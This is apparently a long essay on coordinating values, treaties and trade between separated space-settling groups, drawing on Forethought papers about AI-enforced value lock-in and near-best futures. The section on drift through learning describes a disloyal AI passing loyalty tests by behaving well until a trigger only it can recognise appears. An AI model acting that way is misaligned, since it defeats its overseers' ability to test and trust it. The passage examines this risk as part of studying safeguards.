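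A counter that only goes up passes the test. A machine that has seen two events can report "two so far", and later events will only raise the number. Choosing a single leader fails the test, because a machine that reports A while both A and B are still eligible may turn out to be wrong when later news leaves only B. Allowing up to *k* different decisions instead of one also fails, because once *k* have been reported, another one elsewhere breaks the rule.

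A list of forbidden minds shared among settlements would pass. Any settlement that discovers a kind of mind that suffers adds it to its own copy of the list and tells the others. Each settlement promises not to create any kind of mind on its own copy. Copies will differ for thousands of years, but nobody ever has to withdraw an entry or wait for permission to add one. Messages still matter, since the wardens may go on creating a suffering mind for 2,000 years until the news arrives. But if the planters had written the clause as a list that either side may extend, they would not have needed a reply before the correction took effect, so the flaw in their treaty was partly a drafting mistake.

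A cap on the total number of inhabited worlds would fail. Suppose the wardens insist that the two groups together settle no more than 10,000. Once each side knows of 9,999, neither can safely settle the last one without asking the other. Hellerstein shows that when the parties can't communicate, a task of this kind can't be both correct and always available. A settlement must either wait for an answer or risk breaking the rule, and if expansion has separated the two colonies for good, no answer will ever arrive.

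The groups could avoid this by dividing the cap before they leave, with 5,000 worlds each. Neither would then need to know what the other had done. Hellerstein describes something similar in systems that must agree on a series of decisions. The machines need to coordinate to establish who has authority to decide, but after that they can announce decisions without contradicting earlier ones. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast similarly suggests that people may want to work out some things for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

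Dividing a quota early can leave one group short of places while another has places to spare. If the planters later fill their 5,000 worlds while the wardens leave most of theirs empty, the planters can't use the spare places without asking. The even division of stars in their treaty has the same weakness, and each swap of territory requires an exchange of messages. How much the groups lose depends on how well they can predict their needs before they separate.

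A worse problem with the growing list is that its errors can't be corrected. If someone adds a kind of mind that turns out to be perfectly happy, removing the entry would contradict what other settlements have already announced and need the agreement of everyone who relies on the list. The wardens could also abuse the list by adding every kind of mind the planters might want to create. A rule about what evidence an entry requires would help, but loosening that rule later would also need coordination, so the groups would have to get most of it right before they left.

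## 2022 to 2025: carrying fixed values in place of communicating

A list of forbidden minds or a quota of worlds settles only the questions its drafters foresaw. If the planters and the wardens meet something new after losing contact, each group will have to decide alone, and they will stay coordinated only if they happen to make the same decision. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2022, argues that AI could keep values stable. If that is right, expeditions could carry the same values to places too far apart to communicate.

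### Values stored as minds

Writing preserves people's values poorly. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a technology invented last year, and they didn't record enough of their views for us to work it out. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing values as minds that can answer new questions. Such a mind could be a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain) or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The AGI would first discuss borderline cases at length with the people whose values it had to preserve. It would also keep enough data about them to predict what they would have said about cases they never discussed.

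This could have helped with the flaw in the planters' treaty. Suppose each group had taken a copy of the same judge, who knew what the signatories meant by suffering and why they cared about it. Either group could have asked its judge about the unforeseen kind of mind and got an answer the same day, instead of waiting 4,000 years. Identical judges who hear the same facts should also give the same ruling.

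A judge of this kind could, for example, keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, uphold a religion or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that many sets of values could last almost indefinitely, so the long-run future may depend on which ones people choose to preserve early on.

### Copying without errors

Suppose one bit in the judge's memory records whether a certain kind of mind is forbidden. Each copy of that bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Five copies reduce the risk to about one in 100,000, and seven to about one in three million.

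Somebody also has to check the copies every year and repair any that disagree with the majority. Without these repairs, each copy would be more likely to be wrong than right after 69 years, and from then on extra copies would make the majority less reliable.

A reader asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need to survive a billion years. Finnveden used an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day for ordinary computer memory, and assumed that the system resets every bit once a day to the value held by most copies. The table gives his results and extends them to seven copies and a trillion years.

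| Copies of each bit | Expected errors after a billion years | Expected errors after a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly every bit has flipped | nearly every bit has flipped |
| 3 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

An earthquake can destroy every bit in a machine at once, so Finnveden proposes adding copies in other places. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each day, and destroyed sites are replaced within a day, the chance that at least one site is always working over a billion years is 99.96 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but he thinks a civilisation could easily do this for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

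A lost copy can be replaced within a day only if another copy is in the same settlement, so every settlement needs its own set. If one settlement in each of 17.5 billion galaxies kept five copies, about six million of those settlements would lose all five at some point in a billion years. If each kept eight, the expected number of such losses across all the galaxies would be less than 0.01.

Errors can also build up when the judge reasons through many steps. To prevent this, several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common result. Suppose *k* machines reduce the chance of an error in one step to about *e*^(−*ck*), where *c* depends on the hardware. A computation of *w* steps then produces about *w* × *e*^(−*ck*) errors. To keep that number constant, *k* must grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. A judge that runs for 10²⁴ steps therefore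 needs only about twice as many machines as one that runs for 10¹².

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a single fault has a one in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy in the same way, adding copies cannot reduce the yearly risk below that.

### Drift through learning

Error correction keeps a judge's memory intact and its programs running properly, but it doesn't stop the judge's values from changing as it learns. People's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if the same is true of AGI, new experiences might occasionally shift its values. Goals also depend on other concepts. A judge instructed to prevent suffering might come to understand minds so differently that it could no longer tell what the instruction covered.

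Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original judge in storage and waking a fresh copy for each important decision. The copy would learn only what it needed to know to decide. But if the world had changed a great deal, the briefing alone might sway it. The institution could therefore wake many copies, present the evidence to them in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has probably gone wrong, because the judges would agree that the order shouldn't matter. It is also a warning sign if a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of a later copy's reasoning, is confident that the later copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken.

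Resetting works less well for an engineer, who has to remember earlier work to design a starship. Finnveden and colleagues would have copies that have learned less about the problem approve each design. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system might pass every test by behaving loyally until it receives a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but hard to find. Supervisors would therefore also have to inspect the system's computations directly, and nobody can yet be sure how well that will work.

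An institution that still feared drift could keep its judges away from any argument that unsettled them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, and then all technological progress. Its values would be very stable, but probably nobody would discover any mistake the founders had made.

There is also an ethical difficulty, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge but don't try to resolve. If the judges can suffer, then repeatedly waking, testing and erasing them could be a moral catastrophe. Planters and wardens who used such judges to enforce a ban on creating minds that suffer could be breaking the ban themselves.

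Wei Dai raised another problem in the discussion of the Forethought report. Suppose the founders fix the aim of creating as much happiness as possible, and a judge accepts an argument for a new kind of mind that is supposedly twice as happy for the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in the judge's reasoning, and the new minds aren't what the founders wanted. If every copy of the judge has the same flaw, resetting the judge or having the copies vote won't reveal the mistake.

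Finnveden broadly agreed, and replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. He thought that open-minded civilisations with plenty of time would probably get things right, but was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views, who may also be the keenest to lock in their values.

### Removing outside disruption

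An institution with perfectly stable values can still lose a war. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was defeated after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. It could give every essential job to loyal AI systems, so that no strike or mutiny could bring it down, and build enough of them to watch everyone else. At a minimum, it would probably have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

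Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they pose an existential risk of about one in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A civilisation of machines should do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

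Aliens might still defeat the institution, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. But if it controlled all of its group of galaxies when the expansion of the universe cut that group off from the others, it would never meet an outsider again.

In *Weak point in most important century*, Holden Karnofsky lists many of the same sources of change, including death, the turnover of generations and rulers' inability to monitor everything. He thinks technology could remove most of them, but is less sure about competition between societies. Competition might end if one society got far ahead, if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements were easier to defend than to attack. If it continued, the most productive and aggressive beings might fill the galaxy. He also thinks people might deliberately protect diversity and keep the future unpredictable.

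Karnofsky admits that this is one of the less developed parts of his case for the importance of this century. He relies on Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) for the claim that error correction could make societies extremely stable, so his essay gives that claim little independent support.

Light delay would rule out policing distant settlements from home, so each would need enough loyal systems from the start to protect its values.

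### The same values in every settlement

A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Sun could settle a few neighbouring stars, and messages between them would take a few years to arrive. If it spread much farther, its settlements would have to rely on exact copies of its values instead. Finnveden and colleagues think each expedition could carry such a copy.

Settlements that meet again may have developed different methods, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could settle their differences using procedures fixed before they left. For example, two branches of the planters might meet after a million years and find that one has banned a kind of mind that the other has created by the billion. They could wake a fresh copy of the original judge, show it both sets of records and accept its ruling. But they would have to trust each other's records, and the ruling would come too late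 to help those who had already suffered from the mistake.

Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with complex values would prefer a central interpreter, as far as light delay allowed. The institution could then put great effort into each hard case, and everyone could follow the same ruling even when the right answer was unclear. Finnveden and colleagues consider separate judges riskier because they might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. Distant settlements would need separate judges anyway, because consulting a central interpreter would take too long. If two settlements have a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each new question, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of agreeing on all of the first thousand.

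Groups with different values could use the same methods to enforce a treaty. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, suggests that two countries could design all their military and police systems to obey a treaty, after each had verified that the other's systems would obey it. The planters and the wardens could likewise have their own systems enforce their treaty, but if an inspector missed something before departure, the other side might not find out for 2,000 years.

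Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing information and removing outside threats solid. They are less certain that people could give AI systems the intended values and keep those values from drifting. They are especially confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

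They don't claim that anybody will build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would want one that its founders could never change, and perhaps most people would reach similar views after enough reflection. If every institution that kept doing philosophy reached the same views, only those that refused to do it could preserve different ones. They also don't claim that stability would take great effort, since it might come by default if people stopped ageing, invention ended, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well.

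### Acting together without contact

Groups might also coordinate without contact if each could predict what the other would decide, an idea sometimes called "far coordination". Before leaving, the planters and the wardens could exchange digital copies of their leaders. If the planters later wanted to amend the treaty, they could ask their copy of the wardens' leader and get an answer within hours.

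The planters' copy of the wardens' leader could give consent, but it couldn't tell the real wardens that anything had changed. If the planters discover that a certain kind of mind suffers, the copy may agree that both groups should stop creating such minds, but the wardens will carry on until the news reaches them. Consulting the copy works better for a request that affects only the planters' own territory, such as permission to use a forbidden fuel there.

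It also works only while the real leaders would still decide as their copies do. The groups could make new copies periodically, but then they would have to stay close enough to exchange them. Otherwise the leaders would have to freeze the way they make decisions. If everyone else kept changing, their government might come to seem archaic or even monstrous, so they might have to freeze ordinary citizens' values as well. As a compromise, settlements within each galaxy could keep exchanging copies, while different galaxies drift apart within the limits of a shared constitution.

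Sceptics object that groups with the same aims don't need to coordinate, and that groups with different aims can't reach an agreement without communicating. But groups with the same aims may still need to coordinate, because two of them might both travel to the same star, or each leave it for the other. The second objection is stronger. The groups could agree before departure to follow whatever their copies worked out, but this would work only if the copies on both sides had the same facts.

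A more serious objection is that freezing values prevents improvement as well as decay. If a society that sacrificed people to a rain god had fixed its values, its descendants might still be sacrificing people. Defenders reply that such people probably wanted their society to survive and mistakenly believed that sacrifice brought rain, so they should have fixed the aim of surviving and left their factual beliefs open. But this helps only if people can separate their aims from their beliefs, and some may have valued sacrifice for its own sake. Leaving everything open is also risky, since a later generation with worse values might fix those instead.

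Fixed values help distant settlements act alike, but they also spread any error to all of them. Suppose a civilisation founds 100 settlements of equal size, and any set of values has an even chance of making a settlement worth 1 or 0 on the scale used earlier. If all the settlements share one set, the whole civilisation has an even chance of a near-best future or a worthless one. If each settlement chooses its values independently, the civilisation's total will almost certainly be close to 0.5, and the chance of reaching 0.9 is practically zero. The expected value is 0.5 in both cases, so people who mainly fear disaster should prefer variety, and people who care only about reaching a near-best future should prefer uniformity.

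### Immortality, design and self-modification

Powerful people might also lock in their values without building an archive of judges. MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long anyone could stay in power, and that medicine or mind uploading could remove that limit. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with versions of himself.

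The historical evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years without ageing.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change a great deal, and individuals change theirs within a lifetime. Software can also last forever, but Hanson says it "consistently rots". He adds that no power could count on ruling forever if it eventually had to compete with aliens.

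Hanson's examples are good evidence that long-lived organisations don't automatically keep their values. They are weaker evidence against *AGI and Lock-in*, because no city has been able to consult an exact copy of its founder about whether it has strayed. The comparison with software is a more serious objection. Programs often stop working because the systems around them have changed, even though their own code is intact. A perfectly preserved judge might fail similarly in a world its designers didn't anticipate.

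MacAskill also thinks that people could preserve their values by designing their successors to share them. He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on such subjects, because they would sincerely support the regime. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works the same way, then even in a free society, parents who choose their children's values might end it.

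People may eventually be able to rewrite their own minds as well. A religious believer could make themselves unable to doubt, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants that desire to last, would have little reason to undo the change. A treaty could also require such changes. The wardens might refuse to sign until the planters had made their opposition to suffering irreversible, and would then have to hope that both groups understood suffering correctly.

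At technological maturity, no new invention could unseat rulers, and better forecasting would make them less likely to lose power by mistake. But they wouldn't need all these tools from the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40.

Suppose each of these steps has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Because the steps double in length, 17 of them cover more than a million years, and the rulers have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the risk also halves at each step, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. The crucial moment could therefore come long before anyone knows how to build an institution that lasts a million years, while the planters and wardens are still neighbours. MacAskill thinks lock-in escape velocity may already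 be possible. He suggests that the framers of the American constitution may have achieved it, if AI systems eventually enforce institutions based on their ideas.

Karnofsky adds that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, and that a society that wants lock-in could make it permanent within a few years. If an open society had a one in 1,000 chance of locking itself in each century, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of doing so during a 10,000-year reflection, and would almost certainly do so within a million years.

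### Fixing only a way to change

A civilisation could instead fix only the procedure by which it changes its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every influence except a few that its members endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The institution could use the same archives and judges, but the judges would allow any change that followed the rules, even one the founders would have disliked.

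Light delay makes it hard to decide whose approval a change needs. If any settlement could veto an amendment, approving one could take 200,000 years, with 100,000 for the proposal to cross the Milky Way and another 100,000 for any objections to come back. The settlements could consider several amendments at once, but an amendment that depended on the result of another would have to wait. Silence would also be hard to interpret, because a settlement that hadn't replied might have agreed, died out or never received the proposal.

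If each settlement can make changes alone, nobody has to wait, but their versions diverge. If two groups 2,000 light years apart each make one change a century, each will have made 20 by the time it hears about the other's first. On opposite sides of the Milky Way, each will have made 1,000. They could combine their versions using a fixed rule, such as keeping every protection that either side has added. Like the shared list of forbidden minds, this works as long as nobody wants to remove anything.

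Settlements could also follow the same procedure separately and hope to reach the same conclusions. The planters and the wardens could test how likely this was before they left. They could run the procedure on thousands of copies of their judges, give the copies different experiences and evidence, and count how often the copies agreed. If nearly all of them did, the groups could separate with some confidence that they would keep agreeing, at least about questions like those in the test. If the copies often disagreed, the groups could lock in only the few rules they most wanted to share.

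The procedure might have flaws. A rule requiring near-unanimity would let the wardens block almost any change, while a looser rule might let one persuasive movement rewrite the treaty within a century. In a passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill calls the underlying problem the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. If the groups allow changes to the procedure, they can repair its flaws, but a majority could also use that freedom to ban all further change. Distance would at least slow the damage, since such a movement would need up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way even at light speed.

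## 2025: how much agreement a near-best future needs

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few futures are close to the best one, even among those without a disaster. If nearly all disaster-free futures were that good, groups in different parts of space could let their values drift apart and lose very little. The paper compares a near-best future to a small, distant island that a crew will probably miss unless it is looking for it.

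### One flaw in an otherwise good world

History gives some reason to expect serious mistakes. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and even the victims often didn't see that these were wrong.

A rich, free society could still make new mistakes. It might own digital minds as tools and give them much worse lives than they could have had. Or it might give them the vote, and they might soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster on views that prize distinctively human values. It might fill its worlds with machines in constant bliss, and lose almost everything of value if a good life also requires friendship and knowledge. But if only pleasure matters, a society of scholars and friends would waste most of its resources.

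Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors. Suppose the planters' settlements score 0.95 each for happiness, freedom, variety and scale, but only 0.05 for how they treat digital minds. The average score is 0.77, but the product is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.04. Raising the lowest score to 0.95 would bring the product to about 0.77. That still isn't near-best, because five equal factors must each score about 0.98 for their product to reach 0.9.

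They also give a toy model in which a future's score is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures score at least half of that.

This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get some other things right too. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would achieve half the value of the best one. The model also multiplies the factors, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Someone who would add them instead might be fairly happy with the planters' flawed settlements.

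### Values that keep rising and values that level off

On a "linear" view, value rises in proportion to resources without limit, so twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion reachable galaxies, so on this view a perfect Milky Way with nothing beyond it would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

The planters would also have to use those galaxies well. A few arrangements of matter might produce far more value than all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what future minds could feel. But if the best arrangement is much better than the rest, a near-best future requires most galaxies to contain it, and their inhabitants must know what it is. If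 somebody in the Milky Way discovered it 10 billion years from now, the news could reach only about a sixth of today's reachable universe.

On other views, value levels off as flourishing galaxies are added. One flourishing galaxy might be worth 0.5, nine might be worth 0.9 and 99 might be worth 0.99. Such views avoid the linear view's uncomfortable implication that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

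Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views on which value levels off rarely make a near-best future easy to reach. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then cover so short a stretch of the curve that the view would be linear in practice. The levelling-off helps only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes.

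It then matters how the view counts bad things. Suppose it adds up good and bad things separately, each total levels off at the same rate, and one flourishing star system is enough to bring the good total halfway to its limit. If just one of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe held as much misery as a flourishing one holds happiness, the bad total would also be halfway to its limit, and the future would be worth only about 0.5, even if all the others flourished. On this view, a near-best future needs extraordinary enforcement, because almost no settlement can fail, including those that nobody at home can inspect.

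If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a few miserable star systems hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the main version on which a near-best future may be easy to reach. But they find this version implausible because a tiny change can have an enormous effect. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by flourishing elsewhere, would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system could make it mostly great.

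Someone unsure which view is right could average them. Suppose a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two views that level off. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is 0.53, so it would count as mostly great. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods give the linear view greater weight, which again makes a near-best future a narrow target, though they don't argue strongly for this conclusion. They also mostly set aside views on which some futures can't be compared, so their argument doesn't show that every reasonable view is this demanding.

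### Whether reflection would bring people together

Even if a near-best future is a narrow target, people could still reach it if enough of them aimed for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the same two authors consider whether most people with power would come to agree on the correct moral view and act on it. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough if it didn't motivate them, just as many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

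If people converged in this way, the speed of light would matter much less. Settlements that never communicated would aim for the same kind of future, and even a dictator might eventually work out what was best and do it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen. People with different values agree today about the importance of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. They may agree less when technology lets them pursue their ultimate goals directly. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but they may not be after 100 miles. If moral reflection is like a random walk, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. Planters and wardens who reflected separately for 10,000 years would then be ten times as far apart as after 100. A steady pull towards the truth would change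 this result, but whether there is such a pull is in dispute.

Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. The spread of liberal values may have been a historical accident, or a product of economic conditions that won't last. Many groups also won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but people could still tell the advisers to assume that a particular religion or ideology is correct. Extreme wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but so far, Forethought estimates, billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn each year.

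The main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing outside people's own preferences would draw them to the same answer. Two people might both decide to maximise happiness and still disagree about which experiences are happiest. This disagreement matters a great deal on a linear view, where choosing the wrong experience could lose most of the value, but less on a view that levels off, where many good uses of a galaxy might be good enough.

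A commenter in *How hard to achieve is eutopia* is more hopeful, suggesting that people may disagree about what is best because humanity hasn't yet thought it through carefully. The commenter adds that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might simply prefer a world in which they could bully everyone.

### A trade between planters and wardens

A future could also be near-best when only some people have the right values, provided they can trade with everyone else. Forethought gives the example of a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money.

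Suppose the wardens care mainly about wilderness near home. They value keeping the Local Group wild at 0.9 and keeping all other galaxies wild at 0.1 in total. The planters value every galaxy equally. Each group starts with a claim to half of everything.

| Arrangement | Value to planters | Value to wardens |
|---|---|---|
| Split every region evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wardens keep the Local Group, and the groups split the rest evenly | 0.5 | 0.95 |
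| Wardens keep the Local Group, and planters take the rest | almost 1 | 0.9 |

The last arrangement gives both groups a near-best future by their own standards, even though they still disagree about what galaxies are for.

If the planters started with only 1 per cent of every region, their share of the Local Group would be worth 0.009 to the wardens, who would give up at most 9 per cent of the distant galaxies for it. The planters would then end up with at most 10 per cent of everything. To reach half, they would need to start with at least 5 per cent. But if the wardens valued all the distant galaxies at only 0.01, planters who started with 1 per cent could end up with nearly everything. Trade can therefore help a small minority greatly, but only if the majority cares very little about what the minority wants.

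The planters might also have to compete with other buyers. Few people today care about distant galaxies, so Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. But once people are very rich, some may want galaxies as collector's items or as sites for monuments to themselves.

If the wardens care equally about wilderness in every galaxy, as they might after more reflection, swapping territory doesn't help, because each galaxy the planters gain is a loss to the wardens. The two groups would need what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", a use of the same resources that both of them value. For example, the planters might live in compact artificial habitats and leave every natural planet alone. Both groups would do better with this arrangement than with an even split if each shared galaxy achieved 0.7 of what either group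 wanted, but worse if it achieved only 0.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such compromises are unlikely between two linear views, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific.

They also point out that deals may be easier before people become rich. Many people might at first be satisfied with enough for themselves and their families, but later want as much as they can get. However, sellers in an early deal may not yet know what they are giving up. If the wardens sold their distant claims and then decided that every galaxy mattered equally, they would be left with 55 out of 20 billion. They would have done better to bargain after the long reflection.

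### Threats and other blockers

In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, while in a threat, one side promises to make things worse unless it gets its way. The wardens might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the planters hand over half their galaxies. The planters would then have to give up the territory or risk the wardens creating those minds.

Carrying out threats could do great damage even if it used only a small part of a civilisation's resources. Suppose 1 per cent of resources create the worst possible outcomes and the other 99 per cent create the best. If bad outcomes count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they count 100 times as much, it is worth −0.01, which is worse than extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates the weight at between 4 and 10. At a weight of 10, the future would be worth 0.89,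 just short of near-best by the strict definition.

Advanced AI might create contracts that nobody could break, which would help strangers trade without trusting each other. The same technology might let people prove that they would carry out a threat, which could make threats more effective. Laws could ban threats, but it is hard to define what counts as one. Threatening violence is usually a crime, but telling someone you will be sad unless they give you money isn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept any one rule, and say there is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

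Trade could also fail for other reasons. If only a few people have power, perhaps none of them will hold the right moral view. A majority might ban something that a minority values highly, as many governments ban psychedelic drugs. Or competition might shape the future without anyone choosing it, as in Hanson's race.

MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 0.01 on this scale. He raised his estimate to nearly 0.1 because of the possibility of trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.1 after further analysis.

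In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader complained that the essays assume the future will be good on balance. The reader argued that people may change themselves and their descendants so much that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that such futures are neither unimportant nor very unlikely.

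That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it affects the conclusions people draw. If nine futures out of ten are worth 0.2 and the tenth is worth −2, the average is −0.02, which is worse than extinction. Making the nine good futures perfect would still add 0.72 to that average, while replacing the bad one with extinction would add only 0.2. But if the bad future were worth −10, replacing it would add 1, so preventing it would be the higher priority. MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is usually the higher priority, because he expects terrible outcomes to be less common than missed opportunities and thinks them hard to prevent, though he is far from certain.

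### Which bargains survive separation

Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, when they can trade only claims to places nobody has reached. Some of these bargains would be almost complete when the settlers left, and others would have barely begun.

| Bargain | What the groups can do before leaving | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Divide space into regions | Agree on borders and send probes to the right places | Each group stays out of the other's region |
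| Exchange goods now for galaxies later | Deliver the goods | The group that received them keeps its promise |
| Compensate whichever group loses more galaxies to aliens | Agree on the terms | News travels back and territory changes hands |
| Ban suffering minds | Inspect each other's systems and build in safeguards | Both groups keep to the ban indefinitely |
| Build a shared society | Design its institutions | Members stay in contact |

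Dividing space is the easiest of these deals to keep. If defence-dominance holds, each group can protect its own region without help from the other. Trading present goods for future galaxies is riskier, because whoever receives their side of the trade first has less reason to keep the deal. The planters could ask the wardens to hand over control of the relevant probes before receiving the goods.

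Compensation for losses to aliens might be impossible if the news arrives too late, or never. The groups could avoid this problem by splitting the galaxies alternately in every direction, so that an alien civilisation would take about the same share from both. But they would then have neighbours almost everywhere, with more borders to defend and more opportunities for threats.

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose that aliens may be lying dormant until the universe is colder. They assume that decisions made before launch could last after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions enforce themselves. This assumption is more plausible for borders than for a ban on suffering minds, because a settlement can break the ban without leaving its own territory.

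Distance also makes new threats harder, because the wardens have to deliver a demand and usually have to learn whether the planters complied. If the groups can't exchange messages, neither can bargain this way. But the wardens could build a threat into their probes before departure, when the planters can still give in. If the planters refused and the wardens later regretted the threat, they might be unable to call it off. An agreement against such threats would therefore have to come before the first launch.

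### Values that need contact and values that don't

How much a civilisation loses when its parts separate depends on what it values. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish values that require contact, such as knowledge shared across a civilisation, from values that don't, such as the happiness or beauty of each place. Expanding far beyond a supercluster of galaxies adds much less value of the first kind, because the distant parts can't stay in touch, but distant galaxies remain worth settling for the second.

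The planters' main goal belongs in the second group, because a happy life still counts in full even where no message from home can reach it. Losing contact makes it harder to use those galaxies well, but it doesn't reduce how much they could be worth.

A third hypothetical group, the scholars, cares only about the size of the largest community that can keep learning from itself. The Virgo cluster has about 1,000 galaxies, while the Local Group has 55. If every galaxy could support the same number of scholars, a community in the Local Group would achieve only 5.5 per cent of what it could in Virgo. To get near their best future, the scholars would have to agree to gather in one place. Their need for contact would make trade easier, because they would have little use for galaxies elsewhere and could sell their claims to the planters cheaply.

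A group may care what strangers do even without any contact with them. The planters would be horrified if the wardens created suffering minds, even in a galaxy they could never hear from. In the discussion, Moorhouse describes someone who would consider the future great if their own "neck of the woods" went as they wanted and everyone else avoided anything morally repugnant. That person needs everyone else to keep a few prohibitions, but not to share their ideals. If the planters' view is linear, however, they need most of the universe to be used in almost exactly the right way.

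Variety is an intermediate case. A civilisation that wanted its regions to live differently could assign each one a way of life before departure, but it could not later tell whether two distant regions had become the same.

Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilisation unsure of its values might leave room for other values in a plan that it can't renegotiate, especially ones that are easy to satisfy. If the planters gave up 1 per cent of their galaxies, or 200 million, they would lose only 0.01 on their own view. Those galaxies could provide a near-best future on many views on which value levels off. If the planters think there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that such a view is right, and give the views equal weight, the gift is worth making. Moorhouse and MacAskill also recommend setting aside a small share for views that are easy to satisfy.

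### Whether to aim for the island

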